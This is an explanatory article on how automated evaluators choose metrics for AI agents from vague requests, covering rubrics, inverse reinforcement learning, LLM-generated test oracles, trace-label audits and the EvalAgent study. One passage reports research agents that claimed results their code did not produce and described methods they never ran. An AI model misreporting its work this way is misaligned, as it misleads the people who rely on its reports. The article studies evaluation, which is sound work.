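# Evaluating an AI Agent from a Vague Request: Can an Automated Evaluator Infer the Right Metrics from Behaviour?

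## What "evaluate this agent" leaves undecided

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, usually by calling tools such as a search engine, a database or a program that runs code. To evaluate an agent, a developer runs it on a set of tasks and measures how well it does. Some developers now have a language model do the evaluation, and the instruction can be as short as "evaluate this agent". That instruction doesn't define good performance, so the evaluating model has to supply its own definition.

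### Agents, traces, metrics and judges

*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon's cloud division AWS, describes a hotel-search agent with three tools. One searches Hilton hotels, one calculates the cost of a booking, and one applies a customer's loyalty points. The agent also has a session memory that carries preferences over from one query to the next. A typical query is "Find Hilton hotels in Miami with pool amenities".

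Given that query, the agent might call the search tool, receive eight hotels, look up the prices of two and write a reply. The trace of that run is the recorded sequence of inputs, tool calls, tool results, messages and timings. This agent's traces are long, averaging 245 events. A trace also differs from the outcome. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which can report a booking in its last message when the database holds no reservation.

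A metric is a defined measurement of one aspect of the agent's behaviour. Code can compute some metrics, such as whether the dates in the search call match the dates in the query. Others need a judge, a language model that gives a verdict on a run or an answer, because no simple program can decide whether a hotel is near enough to count as "close to the beach".

A judge usually works from a rubric, a set of criteria that each state one condition the answer should meet. The wording of these criteria matters a good deal. In *Eval-driven development*, Girme, Miller and colleagues describe practice at the travel company Airbnb, where they work. They consider "readable and up to our standards" a poor criterion because people cannot apply it consistently and a model will do no better. Their example of a good rubric gives 1 to clean text and 0 to text with any fault on a list, which includes a sales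 tone, internal jargon and a final exclamation mark. "The listing mentions a pool!" scores 0 because it has two of the listed faults.

### Judging versus evaluation generation

Much of the research on automated evaluation studies judges that apply criteria someone else wrote. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), which tests how agents handle requirements that users leave unstated, gives its judge the user's prompt, the complete rubric with its pass conditions, every action the agent took and the final state of its environment. The judge marks each criterion as pass or fail and gives a reason.

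*AgencyBench* (2026), a benchmark of long agent tasks, compared its judge with four human experts on 50 tasks and found a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The experts scored from the same rubrics as the judge, so the result is good evidence that the judge applies a rubric much as people do. It is no evidence that the rubric contains the right criteria, because a judge could reach 0.93 on a rubric that omits what the user cares about.

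Choosing the criteria is a separate job, which Zhou and colleagues call evaluation generation. The evaluator starts from the agent's code and traces and has to produce the metrics, the code that applies them and a report on the results. Some systems do part of this. In *AdaRubric* (2026), a model reads a task description and writes a rubric with a five-point scale for each dimension. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for software design, models draft yes/no criteria from recorded discussions among experts, and researchers make the final decision on every criterion and weight. An evaluator told only to "evaluate this agent" lacks both the expert discussions and a researcher who can overrule its choices.

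### The open decisions

Zhou and colleagues wrote a generic and a specific request for each agent in their benchmark. The generic request points to the code and traces and ends with "create an evaluation plan". For the hotel agent, the specific request adds what to measure: "how well hotel results match location, dates, and amenity requirements".

Software engineers met the same difficulty decades ago. Many software measurement programmes failed because their objectives were vague or missing, according to *Measurement Frameworks and Standards*. Victor Basili and colleagues at the University of Maryland responded with the Goal/Question/Metric method, in which managers set a goal, turn it into questions, and only then derive metrics. A template from Fraunhofer (2007), a German research organisation, divides the goal into the object under study, the purpose, the focus, the viewpoint and the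 context. The generic request supplies the object and little else. The template lists "evaluate" as a purpose, alongside "predict" and "improve", but *GOAL/QUESTION/METRIC PARADIGM*, another outline of the method, explains purpose as how the results will be used, which the verb alone does not specify. The specific request adds a focus, but neither request gives a viewpoint, and a traveller, the hotel chain and the engineer who pays for the tool calls might each want something different measured.

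For an agent, the missing parts come down to seven decisions.

The request doesn't state the purpose of the evaluation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, puts this decision first in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) because it shapes all the later ones. NIST's draft guidance for the United States, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, also begins with objectives. Anthropic distinguishes two common purposes. A capability evaluation measures what an agent can do, and should start from a low pass rate so that there is room to improve. A regression evaluation checks that the agent still handles its old tasks, and should score close to 100%. If the hotel agent passes 70% of its queries, that is a promising start for a capability evaluation but a serious fault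 in a regression evaluation.

A request to "evaluate this agent" leaves open what counts as success. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* opens with a customer who wants a quiet room. The agent reports that it has added the request, but the field in the booking record stays empty. Microsoft therefore defines success mainly by the records left at the end of a run. A search agent may change no records, so its evaluator must pick another measure, such as whether the reply lists suitable hotels, whether the price is correct, or whether the customer goes on to book.

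Success can also mean succeeding once or succeeding every time. An agent with a 75% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in three independent attempts about 98% of the time, but in all three only about 42% of the time. Microsoft found that, over twenty attempts per task, GPT-5.4 completed 91% of 507 tasks at least once but only 25% every time. Even a careful definition of success can miss a good result. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task as written after finding a loophole in the policy that served the user better.

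The request leaves open which failures matter most. The International Network gives the example of a hiring tool. One firm may want recall, to avoid missing strong candidates, while another may want precision, to filter out weak ones. The hotel agent has the same trade-off between listing every hotel with a pool and listing none without one. The request also leaves open how much an error's severity should count. A plain count of errors would give a clumsy sentence the same weight as a booking for the wrong week. In the 59 traces used in *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025), experts had marked 281 errors and graded 57 as low-impact, 95 as medium and 129 as high.

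Practitioners disagree about whether to grade an agent's answer or the steps it took to reach it. Anthropic recommends grading what the agent produced rather than its path, because agents regularly find valid approaches that their designers did not anticipate. Microsoft likewise holds that an agent does nothing wrong by skipping a redundant customer lookup. Girme and colleagues consider the final answer insufficient, since a correct one can hide wrong tool parameters or broken reasoning. Jia and colleagues add that an agent may fulfil the user's goal perfectly by a roundabout path. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes the same division among the metrics in use, with success rates measuring the outcome and planning and tool-use metrics measuring the steps.

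The conflict is smaller than it looks. Anthropic's own example of a refund agent includes a required identity check, and Microsoft tests tool calls wherever a task requires or forbids one. The agent's route matters when a rule governs it or it affects cost. If the hotel agent quotes the right price without calling its pricing tool, a developer who thinks it guessed will want a metric for that, but one who knows the price was in session memory will not.

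A vague request leaves both the pass threshold and the criteria's weights undecided, and the two choices interact. AgencyBench scores a run by the share of criteria it meets and passes it at 60%. A code template in the system of Zhou and colleagues sets the threshold for a judge's task-completion score at 0.7. Both are designers' defaults. Suppose a reply lists Miami hotels with pools, but for the wrong dates. With equal weights on location, dates and amenities, it scores 67%, which would pass at 60% and fail at 70%. If dates carry half the weight, it scores 50% and fails at either threshold. Anthropic also describes a rule that requires every criterion to be met, which makes the weights irrelevant. That rule is probably right for a traveller with fixed dates, but somebody browsing for next summer may not mind the wrong dates.

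*Test cases.* Queries about pools in Miami will never test the loyalty-points tool, whatever the metrics are. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, and including cases where a behaviour should not occur. For web search, its team needed both questions that call for a search and questions that don't, because a test with only the first kind rewards an agent that searches for everything. Writing sound cases is hard even for specialists. According to the page for *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a widely used test of customer-service agents, 24 of its 50 tasks have known faults in their grading or specification, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies.

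### What the specific request settles

The longer wording for the hotel agent helps with some of these decisions and does nothing for others.

| Decision | What the specific request fixes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Nothing | Launch decision, regression check, search for faults |
| Success | Match on location, dates and amenities | How close a match has to be; once or every time |
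| Worst failures | Mismatches come before, say, slow replies | The order among the three; missed hotels against unsuitable ones |
| Answer or route | The results, so mainly the answer | Whether any step is compulsory |
| Threshold | Nothing | All of it |
| Weights | Nothing | All of it |
| Test cases | Queries need a place, dates and amenities | Which ones, how many, how difficult |

Even a metric that looks settled, such as location, can be scored in different ways. Zhou and colleagues print two generated programs for it. The first matches strings. For a query about San Francisco's Financial District, it gives 1 if the reply mentions the district, 0.5 if it mentions only the city, and 0 otherwise. It gives 0 for every place outside its short list. The second passes the query and the reply to a judge, which considers city and district, proximity and general area and returns a number between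 0 and 1. The first program is plainly worse, but it has a rule for a reply that names the right city and the wrong district, whereas the judge scores that case afresh each time.

The specific request also omits price and loyalty points, which account for two of the agent's three tools. The developer may think they are unimportant, may have already tested them, or may not have thought of them. An evaluator that follows the wording strictly will ignore them, while one that adds metrics for them risks making the result the developer wanted harder to find.

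### What the evaluator can use instead

Where the request gives no answer, an evaluator can look for one in six places.

The source code shows what the developer thought was worth building. A tool for loyalty points suggests that points matter to somebody, but gives little indication of how much. The system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer gives the model, may contain explicit rules, and a rule such as "always confirm the dates before searching" can be used as a criterion almost word for word. Tool descriptions list the inputs that each tool needs, which provides conditions that code can check. Traces show which queries came in and how the agent handled them, but don't establish how it should have handled them.

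User feedback comes closest to a statement of what people want. Anthropic notes that it often correlates with the product's goals and reveals problems nobody anticipated. But a new agent has no user feedback yet. Feedback is also sparse and skewed towards severe faults, and users rarely explain what went wrong.

That leaves general knowledge of similar agents, which a language model has plenty of. AdaRubric uses it to write criteria for a given task. Jia and colleagues offer a ready-made set of metrics for any agent, including goal fulfilment, plan quality, tool calling and efficiency. From general knowledge, an evaluator can reasonably infer that a hotel agent should quote correct prices. But this knowledge describes only typical agents and users. Girme and colleagues warn that a team may ship a product because it scored well on "helpfulness", even though the metric missed the failure that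 users actually ran into.

Thresholds and weights are the hardest to recover from any of these. A system prompt could contain them, but they usually depend on how serious a mistake would be for the developer's business and customers. Girme and colleagues want a named person to make the final call on what counts as good behaviour, and Anthropic holds that the people closest to the product and its users are best placed to define success. Anthropic also notes that two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about how the agent should handle edge cases. An automated evaluator given a generic request has no such person to consult, and often no specification. It can still produce sensible-looking metrics and working code, but it may evaluate prices when the developer was worried about dates. The question is when its metrics are the ones the user would have wanted.

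## What a record of behaviour can and cannot show

When a request is vague, traces are often the most plentiful evidence an evaluator has. They are enough for some metrics, but others also require a decision about what the agent is for. Still others require evidence that traces don't contain, however many the developer supplies.

### Three groups of metrics

Some behaviour is visibly faulty whatever the agent's purpose. A tool call may return an error, the agent may send the same search six times in a row, or a hotel agent may quote $180 a night after the pricing tool returned $210. An evaluator finds these faults by comparing one part of the trace with another.

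Evidence of this kind does bear on success. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) had a judge read traces from two agent benchmarks without knowing which runs had succeeded. The judge marked whether each run broke rules about tool use, recovery from errors and consistent tracking of state. Inconsistent state tracking was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. But the researchers needed the benchmarks' answer keys to tell which runs had failed. Without them, they could have counted the inconsistencies but not shown that they were more common in failed runs. One of the benchmarks was τ-bench's airline tasks, and the known faults in those tasks may have affected which runs were classed as failures.

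The checks also depend on how much the record contains. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 800 runs in which agents carried out scientific research from first idea to final report. Some agents claimed results their code did not produce, or described methods their logs show they never ran. On 50 runs that experts had labelled, a judge that saw only the transcript found 63.5% of the failure patterns, while a judge that could also open the code, logs and data files found 80.7%. The second judge also had a more detailed rubric, so access to the files may not explain the whole gain.

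A second group of metrics requires an assumption about the agent's goal. Whether a hotel is suitable depends on what the traveller wanted, which an evaluator can often learn from the query in the trace. It can derive checks on the brand, city and pool from "Find Hilton hotels in Miami with pool amenities". In doing so, it assumes that the agent's job is to give users what they ask for. That assumption is safe for hotel search but less safe for a refund agent, which should refuse some requests.

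A record of behaviour isn't enough to measure the third group of metrics. This group includes any metric that depends on the relative harm of different errors, since a trace of a booking for the wrong week doesn't show how much the mistake harmed the customer or the hotel. It also includes metrics that depend on outside facts. If the search tool lists a pool that closed last month, the query, the tool result and the reply will be consistent with each other, and all the checks will pass.

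Missing actions are also hard to detect from a trace. A trace records the calls an agent made, so an agent that never applies loyalty points leaves no faulty event to score. An evaluator would have to know that the customer was entitled to use points to notice the omission. User feedback or a known outcome could supply some of this evidence, but neither is part of the agent's behaviour.

### Ten hotel searches

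In an invented example, a developer hands over traces of ten runs of the hotel agent. Every query gives a city, dates and one amenity, and none mentions price. In each run the search tool returns several available hotels with their prices and amenities, and the agent recommends the cheapest. In six runs the cheapest hotel has the requested amenity. In the other four it doesn't, but a more expensive one does.

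The agent scores 10/10 on "returns the cheapest available hotel" and 6/10 on "meets the stated amenities". Both scores are accurate, and an evaluator can compute them from the traces without any doubtful judgement, but only the second shows that the agent fails two customers in five.

The agent's behaviour gives no reason to prefer the amenities metric. If anything, it favours the other metric, because the lowest price is the only thing all ten runs have in common. An evaluator that scored the agent against its apparent goal, finding the cheapest hotel, would give it full marks.

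The queries are a better guide. In all ten, the traveller asks for an amenity and never for a low price, so an evaluator that reads them should measure amenities. That would be the right choice for most hotel agents, but it could be wrong if the developer built the agent for a company whose travel policy requires the cheapest room. Travellers who don't mention price may also still care about it, since few bother to say that they would rather not overpay. The queries also leave the strength of each wish unclear. "With a pool" sounds like a condition and "ideally with a gym" like a preference, but neither phrase shows how much extra the traveller would pay.

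Suppose the developer now changes the agent to recommend the cheapest hotel with the amenity, then reruns the ten queries.

| Metric | Original agent | Changed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the cheapest available hotel | 10/10 | 6/10 |
| Meets the stated amenities | 6/10 | 10/10 |
| Returns the cheapest hotel with the stated amenities | 6/10 | 10/10 |

With equal weights on price and amenities, the two versions tie at 80%. If amenities have weight w and price has weight 1 − w, the original agent scores 10 − 4w out of ten and the changed agent scores 6 + 4w. The change is therefore an improvement only if w exceeds one half, and the traces of the two versions don't contain w.

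The metric in the last row avoids the tie because its wording already includes the decision that the amenity is a requirement and that price matters only among hotels that meet it. Many developers would agree with that decision. But in all twenty runs this metric gives the same result as "meets the stated amenities", so the runs give no reason to choose one over the other. The two would give different results only if an agent recommended an expensive hotel with a pool when a cheaper one with a pool was on the list.

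A thousand more traces of the original agent would make the estimates of 100% and 60% more precise, but they would not help the evaluator decide which figure to report as the agent's success rate.

### Why many objectives fit the same behaviour

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have dealt with this difficulty since at least 2000. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each situation or action has a number attached to it, called a reward, and a system learns behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to recover the reward from the behaviour.

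Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards make an observed policy optimal. A policy is a rule that selects an action in every state. For simplicity, label the action that the policy selects in each state as action 1. Let P₁ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another under that action, Pₐ the same matrix for an alternative action a, R the list of rewards for the states, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The total discounted reward from each state is then (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when no alternative action leads to better states on average:

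(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, in every state and for every alternative a.

A reward of zero everywhere, or any other constant reward, satisfies this condition for any policy because every policy then earns the same reward. Many other rewards usually satisfy it too. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy. They suggest choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. They also add a penalty that favours rewards confined to a few states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. These rules of thumb pick out one reward, but they don't establish that it is the one the actor was pursuing.

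Ng and Russell assume that the observed behaviour is optimal. An evaluator can't assume that, since it is trying to find out how good the agent is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption. They describe an actor by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns a reward into a policy and so contains all the actor's skill and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

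Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward R there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. A planner that produces π whatever the reward is enough to prove this. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward. Watching for longer cannot help, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows the policy perfectly.

Preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy when too many fit, cannot separate a goal from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. They show in Proposition 7 that three absurd explanations are among the simplest that fit any policy: the actor has no goal, its only goal is to do exactly what it does, or its goal is to avoid doing what it does and it always makes the worst choice. They show in Proposition 8 that reversing both the planner and the reward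 of any explanation gives another of comparable complexity. Both results require a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, and they support this with informal arguments. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner, and that observation can't supply them.

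The ten hotel searches fit this scheme. Either the agent's goal is to find the cheapest hotel and it always succeeds, or its goal is to find the right amenities and it succeeds six times in ten. The explanation that an actor's only goal is to do what it does corresponds to a metric that awards a point for whatever the agent did, so every agent scores 100%. An evaluator that infers the goal from the behaviour and assumes the agent is competent will tend towards metrics like this.

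An evaluator is in one respect worse off than the theory of inverse reinforcement learning suggests, because the theory assumes that the observed behaviour comes from the person whose preferences matter. A trace shows the agent's behaviour, but the preferences belong to the developer and the users. Even a perfect account of what the agent pursues would not establish what they want.

In other respects an evaluator is much better off. The theory works only with states and actions, while an evaluator can read queries, system prompts and tool names, where people have stated some of their intentions. The theorem also treats every possible assignment of numbers as a candidate reward. A language model can dismiss nearly all of them from general knowledge, because hardly anybody builds a hotel agent to annoy guests. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people do the same. They routinely judge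 one another's aims and often agree, so they must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone.

An evaluator also doesn't have to commit to one objective. A system that acts on an inferred reward does. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem from Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy such a system follows, some reward makes its loss at least half of the worst possible. An evaluator can report price and amenities side by side and leave the choice to the developer. That works for two metrics but less well for twenty, and it fails if the developer wanted a single pass-or-fail result.

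An evaluator can therefore still choose good metrics under the theorem, but it must rely partly on text and prior knowledge, and more traces cannot replace either.

### The oracle problem in software testing

Software testers face a similar problem, and researchers have measured its effects. A unit test runs a piece of code on some input and compares the result with an expected result, which testers call the oracle. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (2025), the oracle should capture the intended design and not merely what the code does. A model that sees only the code may confuse the two and write a test that a faulty program passes.

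Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, tested whether models confuse what code does with what it is meant to do, using code from 24 Java repositories. They showed four models code with an assertion (a statement of the expected result) and asked whether the assertion was correct. In some cases, they had introduced a fault into the code but kept a correct assertion. A model that judged by the intended behaviour would accept that assertion equally often with either version of the code. GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% of correct assertions when the code was correct and 47% when it was faulty. Codestral, a model specialised in programming, accepted 81% and 72%.

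Names also mattered. When the researchers replaced descriptive names in developers' tests with labels such as "test0" and "var0", GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.1%. To infer intent, the models evidently relied in part on words that people had chosen. The names of an agent's tools and their inputs might help an evaluator in the same way.

Newer models have the same weakness. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write programs for three standard benchmarks and kept only the faulty programs. Tests the models then wrote from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests they wrote after the faulty code.

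Showing a model the code as well as the description lowered fault detection by 13.2 points on average. Adding the description to the code raised detection by only 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant. Detection was 10.6 to 14.0 points higher with deliberately weakened descriptions alone than with the full description and the code. Tests based on the description alone often triggered the faults less than the other tests did, so they probably detected more faults because their expected results were more accurate.

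This is a warning for evaluators, because a trace resembles the condition with both sources. It contains the user's query, which describes the task, and a long record of what the agent did, which could lead the evaluator to neglect the query. But the experiment included only faulty programs, so it can't show the effect of seeing correct code, and a trace differs from source code in many ways. Only a comparison of evaluators with and without traces can show whether traces have the same effect.

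The confusion also occurs in large, mature software projects. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) took 145 past changes to the scientific and data libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They injected small faults that the projects' own tests missed, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write new tests for the changed code. Between 8% and 17% of the new tests passed on the faulty version and failed on the correct one, so they would start failing as soon as somebody fixed the fault. Only 2.4% to 4.8% caught the fault. In one SciPy case, the fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, and the new test expected an ordinary call to raise an error.

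The procedure contributed to this result because, like existing tools, it had the model revise each test until it passed on the code at hand, which in effect assumes that the code is correct. An evaluator that adjusts its metrics until they give sensible-looking scores on the current agent makes a similar assumption. Such mistakes also last. When the researchers followed the fault-enforcing tests through later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% still accepted their fault at the end.

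A model without access to the code can make the opposite mistake and invent requirements. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, gave a model a short description of each of eight small programming tasks and varied what else it received before it wrote tests. Of the 48 programs tested, 30 were faulty.

| What the test writer received | Faulty programs caught |
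|---|---|
| Short description, with an instruction to plan the coverage first | 2 of 30 |
| Short description, with an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 of 30 |
| Full specification as a paragraph | 27 of 30 |
| Full specification as separate rules, with one test for each | 30 of 30 |

On three trickier tasks, the test writer rejected correct code in 33% of its checks when it had only the short description and the instruction about edge cases, and in none when it had the specification. One task was to convert a positive whole number into a spreadsheet column name. In all three attempts without the specification, the test writer assumed that zero should cause an error, although the reference program returns an empty string. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) gives a similar example from sorting, where a test that requires a particular order among equal items adds a requirement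 nobody stated. For the hotel agent, the equivalent would be a metric that deducts points for listing fewer than five hotels.

Haeri and Ghelichi used short tasks and chose the edge cases themselves, which helps explain the perfect score. The advantage persisted on code from two established language-processing libraries, with 90% of faults detected against 40%. Two further checks bear on vague requests. When they removed the rules about invalid inputs from the specification, detection fell from 30 faults to 6, although the remaining tests stayed accurate. When a model wrote its own rules from the short description, it recovered only part of the benefit, because it mostly restated the description.

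A written specification does not guarantee good tests, however. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), test suites detected at most about 30% of faults, even when the model had an explicit specification and inputs that triggered the faults. What a model tries to cover with its tests still makes a large difference. In *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026), tests that a model added to a suite to cover more of the task description detected 48.9% of faults on one benchmark and 57.4% on another, compared with 18.2% and 23.5% for tests added to cover more of the code.

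### When a label misdescribes the run

Metrics that an evaluator can read directly from the trace avoid most of these problems, but the rule that assigns a label may not measure what the label suggests. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka audited several such rules in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (October 2026).

Their agents used a calculator that sometimes gave wrong results to solve school-level maths problems from GSM8K, a standard set. Each call had a 15% chance of an error, such as a number that was off by one or had two digits swapped. The agents had no warning. The researchers recorded both the true and the returned values, so they knew where each error entered. The main audit covered eight models on 500 problems, with two runs per problem, giving up to 1,000 traces per model.

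One rule compared the final answer with the answer key. Another searched the agent's later steps for the faulty value or the true one. The verification rule counted a re-check whenever the agent sent the calculator an expression it had sent in an earlier step.

Together, the rules often gave a misleading picture. Suppose the calculator returns 29 where the true value is 30, and the agent continues with 30 without comment. The fault has not spread and the agent has not repeated the call, so both labels are correct under their rules. But a developer who sees "no verification" may conclude that the agent trusts its tools blindly, when it has just corrected one. Adeniji and colleagues call this a silent override. Silent overrides made up 10% of classifiable faults for nemotron-3-ultra, 57% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 85% for Mistral-Large-3. These shares are approximate because the detection rule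 relies partly on keywords and misses many cases.

The verification rule also counted checks that agents had not made. One researcher reviewed 81 traces and disagreed with the rule's label on 14. In 12 of those, the rule had counted a repeated call as a check when it wasn't one, for example because the agent was stuck in a loop. Raw agreement was 83%, but kappa was only 0.29 because most of the traces contained no verification. Two annotators who could not see the automatic labels then judged 40 randomly chosen traces. They agreed in every case on whether the final answer was correct, but their kappa with each other on verification was also 0.29. If people reading the same trace can't agree on whether an agent checked its work, a better rule won't solve the problem until someone defines what counts as checking.

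The way researchers count can distort results too. For nemotron-3-ultra, traces with a fault were about 26 points less accurate than traces without one. But an agent that struggles makes more calls and so encounters more faults. When the researchers compared traces only by whether the first call was faulty, which is random, the gap shrank to 8.4 points. In another test, gpt-oss-20b scored 52% with no faults injected, but much of the shortfall came from the server, which had returned some of the model's tool calls as plain text. On the traces the server handled properly, the model scored 97%.

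That test belonged to a second task, in which five models answered 280 chemistry questions by looking up molecular energies that they could not work out themselves. When a lookup returned a wrong value, the agents used it in 681 of the 702 cases that the researchers could classify. They repeated only 2 of 718 faulty lookups. On the maths problems, three of the models had repeated between 41% and 70% of the faulty calculator calls, but on the chemistry questions no model repeated any. The numbers and the injected errors differed between the two tasks, so Adeniji and colleagues claim only the direction of the change, not its size. Even so, a verification rate measured on easy queries is a poor guide to the rate on harder ones.

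The audited rules came from the researchers' own software, and other rules or a good judge might do better. Adeniji and colleagues recommend that, along with each label, evaluators report the evidence for it, whether the question applied to that run, whether something cut the run short, and any human corrections.

Their two tasks also cast doubt on counting the answers that contradict tool results, a metric that seemed to need no assumption about the goal. On the maths problems, it would penalise an agent for correcting a broken calculator. On the chemistry questions, it would flag almost nothing, because the agents repeated the false values. The metric is sound only if the tools are reliable, and an ordinary trace may not show whether they are, because it lacks the true values that these researchers recorded.

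## How an automated evaluator turns code and traces into metrics

Traces can't establish what a developer wants, but an automated evaluator still has to pick some metrics and write code for them. Zhou and colleagues examined what coding assistants produce when given this task. A coding assistant is a language model that can read and edit files and run commands, so it already has the programming skills the task requires. The researchers also built EvalAgent, which adds written guidance on evaluation to such an assistant. When the request is vague, that guidance determines much of what EvalAgent measures.

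### Coding assistants without guidance

The study compares EvalAgent with four simpler set-ups on the same 20 agents.

In the simplest setup, a single prompt contains the agent's code, its traces and the request, and the model writes the finished evaluation code in its reply. The model has no tools, so it can't run that code or go back to check a file.

The other three set-ups use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which can explore files, run programs and search the web in up to 50 tool calls. In one, the assistant gets the agent's source code but no traces. In another, it gets both and starts writing evaluation code immediately. In the last, it gets both but first writes an evaluation plan and then implements it.

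The table gives averages for the 20 agents when the request was generic and the model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last two columns count the agents for which the evaluation code used each method, and some evaluations used both or neither.

| Set-up | Metric classes | Lines of code | Files | Keyword counts | A judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 4.9 | 694 | 3.4 | 12 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
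| Assistant with code only | 7.1 | 1,068 | 5.1 | 12 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Assistant with code and traces | 7.2 | 844 | 5.4 | 7 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Assistant that plans first | 12.0 | 1,902 | 8.6 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| EvalAgent | 1.4 | 289 | 2.0 | 4 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

A metric class is a block of code that defines one metric. The number of metric classes is only a rough guide to the number of metrics, because a program can also compute a metric in an ordinary function.

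Zhou and colleagues identify three recurring faults, and the first is an excess of metrics. They describe 12 or more per agent as typical of unguided assistants, but only the assistant that planned first averaged that many. The others averaged between five and seven. Many of these metrics are operational, such as latency percentiles and token counts, which are easy to calculate from a trace but reveal little about whether a traveller got a suitable hotel. A developer who receives 12 scores also has to work out which ones matter, which the vague request had left undecided.

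The assistants also wrote more code than they needed. The assistant that planned first wrote about twice as much code to evaluate an agent as the agent itself contained, and the benchmark's agents average 957 lines each. For an agent that provides information about cities, it wrote 2,290 lines in 22 files, some of which the main program never used, while EvalAgent wrote 207 lines in two files. For 11 of the 20 agents, the assistant that planned first wrote report generators that nothing called. For 19, the assistant that had only the code wrote test files that it never ran. The extra code makes it harder for a developer to find out what a score means.

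The third fault is a mismatch between the plan and the code. For a career-advice agent, the assistant wrote a 1,031-line plan that called for a subject expert to rate answers from 1 to 5, but the code checked for keywords instead. A program can't consult an expert, so the code needed some substitute, but a judge with a rubric would have been much closer to the plan. For a trip planner, the code used regular expressions (patterns for matching text) to look for 30 action verbs in the itinerary. The sentence "the museum was closed" scored the same as a detailed plan for a visit.

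This fault is probably the worst of the three for someone who made a vague request. A busy developer is more likely to read the plan than the code, and could approve sensible criteria without realising that the scores come from something else.

The assistant with only code had no plan to depart from, but it also used keyword counts. It evaluated a medical-records agent by counting terms such as "diagnosis" and "medication". Under that rule, "The diagnosis is incorrect" scores as well as "The diagnosis is Type 2 Diabetes".

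Access to traces changed the kind of metric that assistants wrote. The assistant used a judge for 14 of the 20 agents when it had only their code, but for nine when it also had traces. Zhou and colleagues found that it had turned towards measuring durations and counting calls. Chance could account for part of the difference in such a small sample, and the evaluations written with traces still tended to win in direct comparisons. But the shift fits the concern from software testing that a detailed record of behaviour can distract a model from the purpose of the task.

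Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. A current assistant may well over-build less, but better programming skills would still not supply the missing information about what the developer wanted.

### EvalAgent's skills and stages

EvalAgent uses the same version of Claude Code as the unguided assistants. It differs in having three kinds of "evaluation skills", which are packages of guidance that the assistant loads at the stage where it needs them.

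Some are written procedures. The planning procedure has the assistant study the agent's design and traces, then choose metrics that each measure a different aspect of the agent's behaviour. The coding procedure has the assistant build a minimal working version first, follow the plan exactly and review the result.

Others are reusable code and templates, including a blank plan, a blank report and working examples of how to read traces and define metrics. The examples use DeepEval, an open-source library for evaluating language models.

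The third kind is live documentation. Software libraries change after a model's training ends, so a model may write calls that no longer work. EvalAgent must therefore look up the current documentation through a service called Context7 before using an evaluation library. With Sonnet 4.5, this raised the share of evaluations that ran and gave non-trivial results on the first attempt from 20% to 65%.

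The documentation could also change what an evaluator measured. The two programs for scoring a hotel's location come from this comparison. Without documentation, the evaluator had no working way to call a judge, so it matched strings instead. An evaluator may therefore use a poor metric because it can't get a better one to run, whatever the request and the traces contain.

The skills support a process of six stages.

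| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Source code, traces and the user's request | A description of the agent, metrics with scoring rubrics, and test scenarios |
| Test cases | The plan | A file of queries, each with a category and an expected behaviour |
| Instrumentation | The agent's source code | The same agent with a few extra lines that record its runs |
| Trace collection | The instrumented agent and the test cases | Traces reduced to operations, inputs, outputs, tool details and timings |
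| Code generation | The plan, the traces and current documentation | Python code for the metrics, a main program that applies them, and the scores |
| Reporting | The scores | A summary, an analysis of each metric, causes of failure and ranked fixes |

Some requirements come from the test cases rather than the planning stage. One sample test case has the query "What are the latest developments in AI?" and expects the agent to search the web and give a factual answer. That expectation is sensible, but it makes a web search compulsory when nobody had asked for one. Developers can avoid such additions by supplying their own test cases, since EvalAgent accepts any file in the right format.

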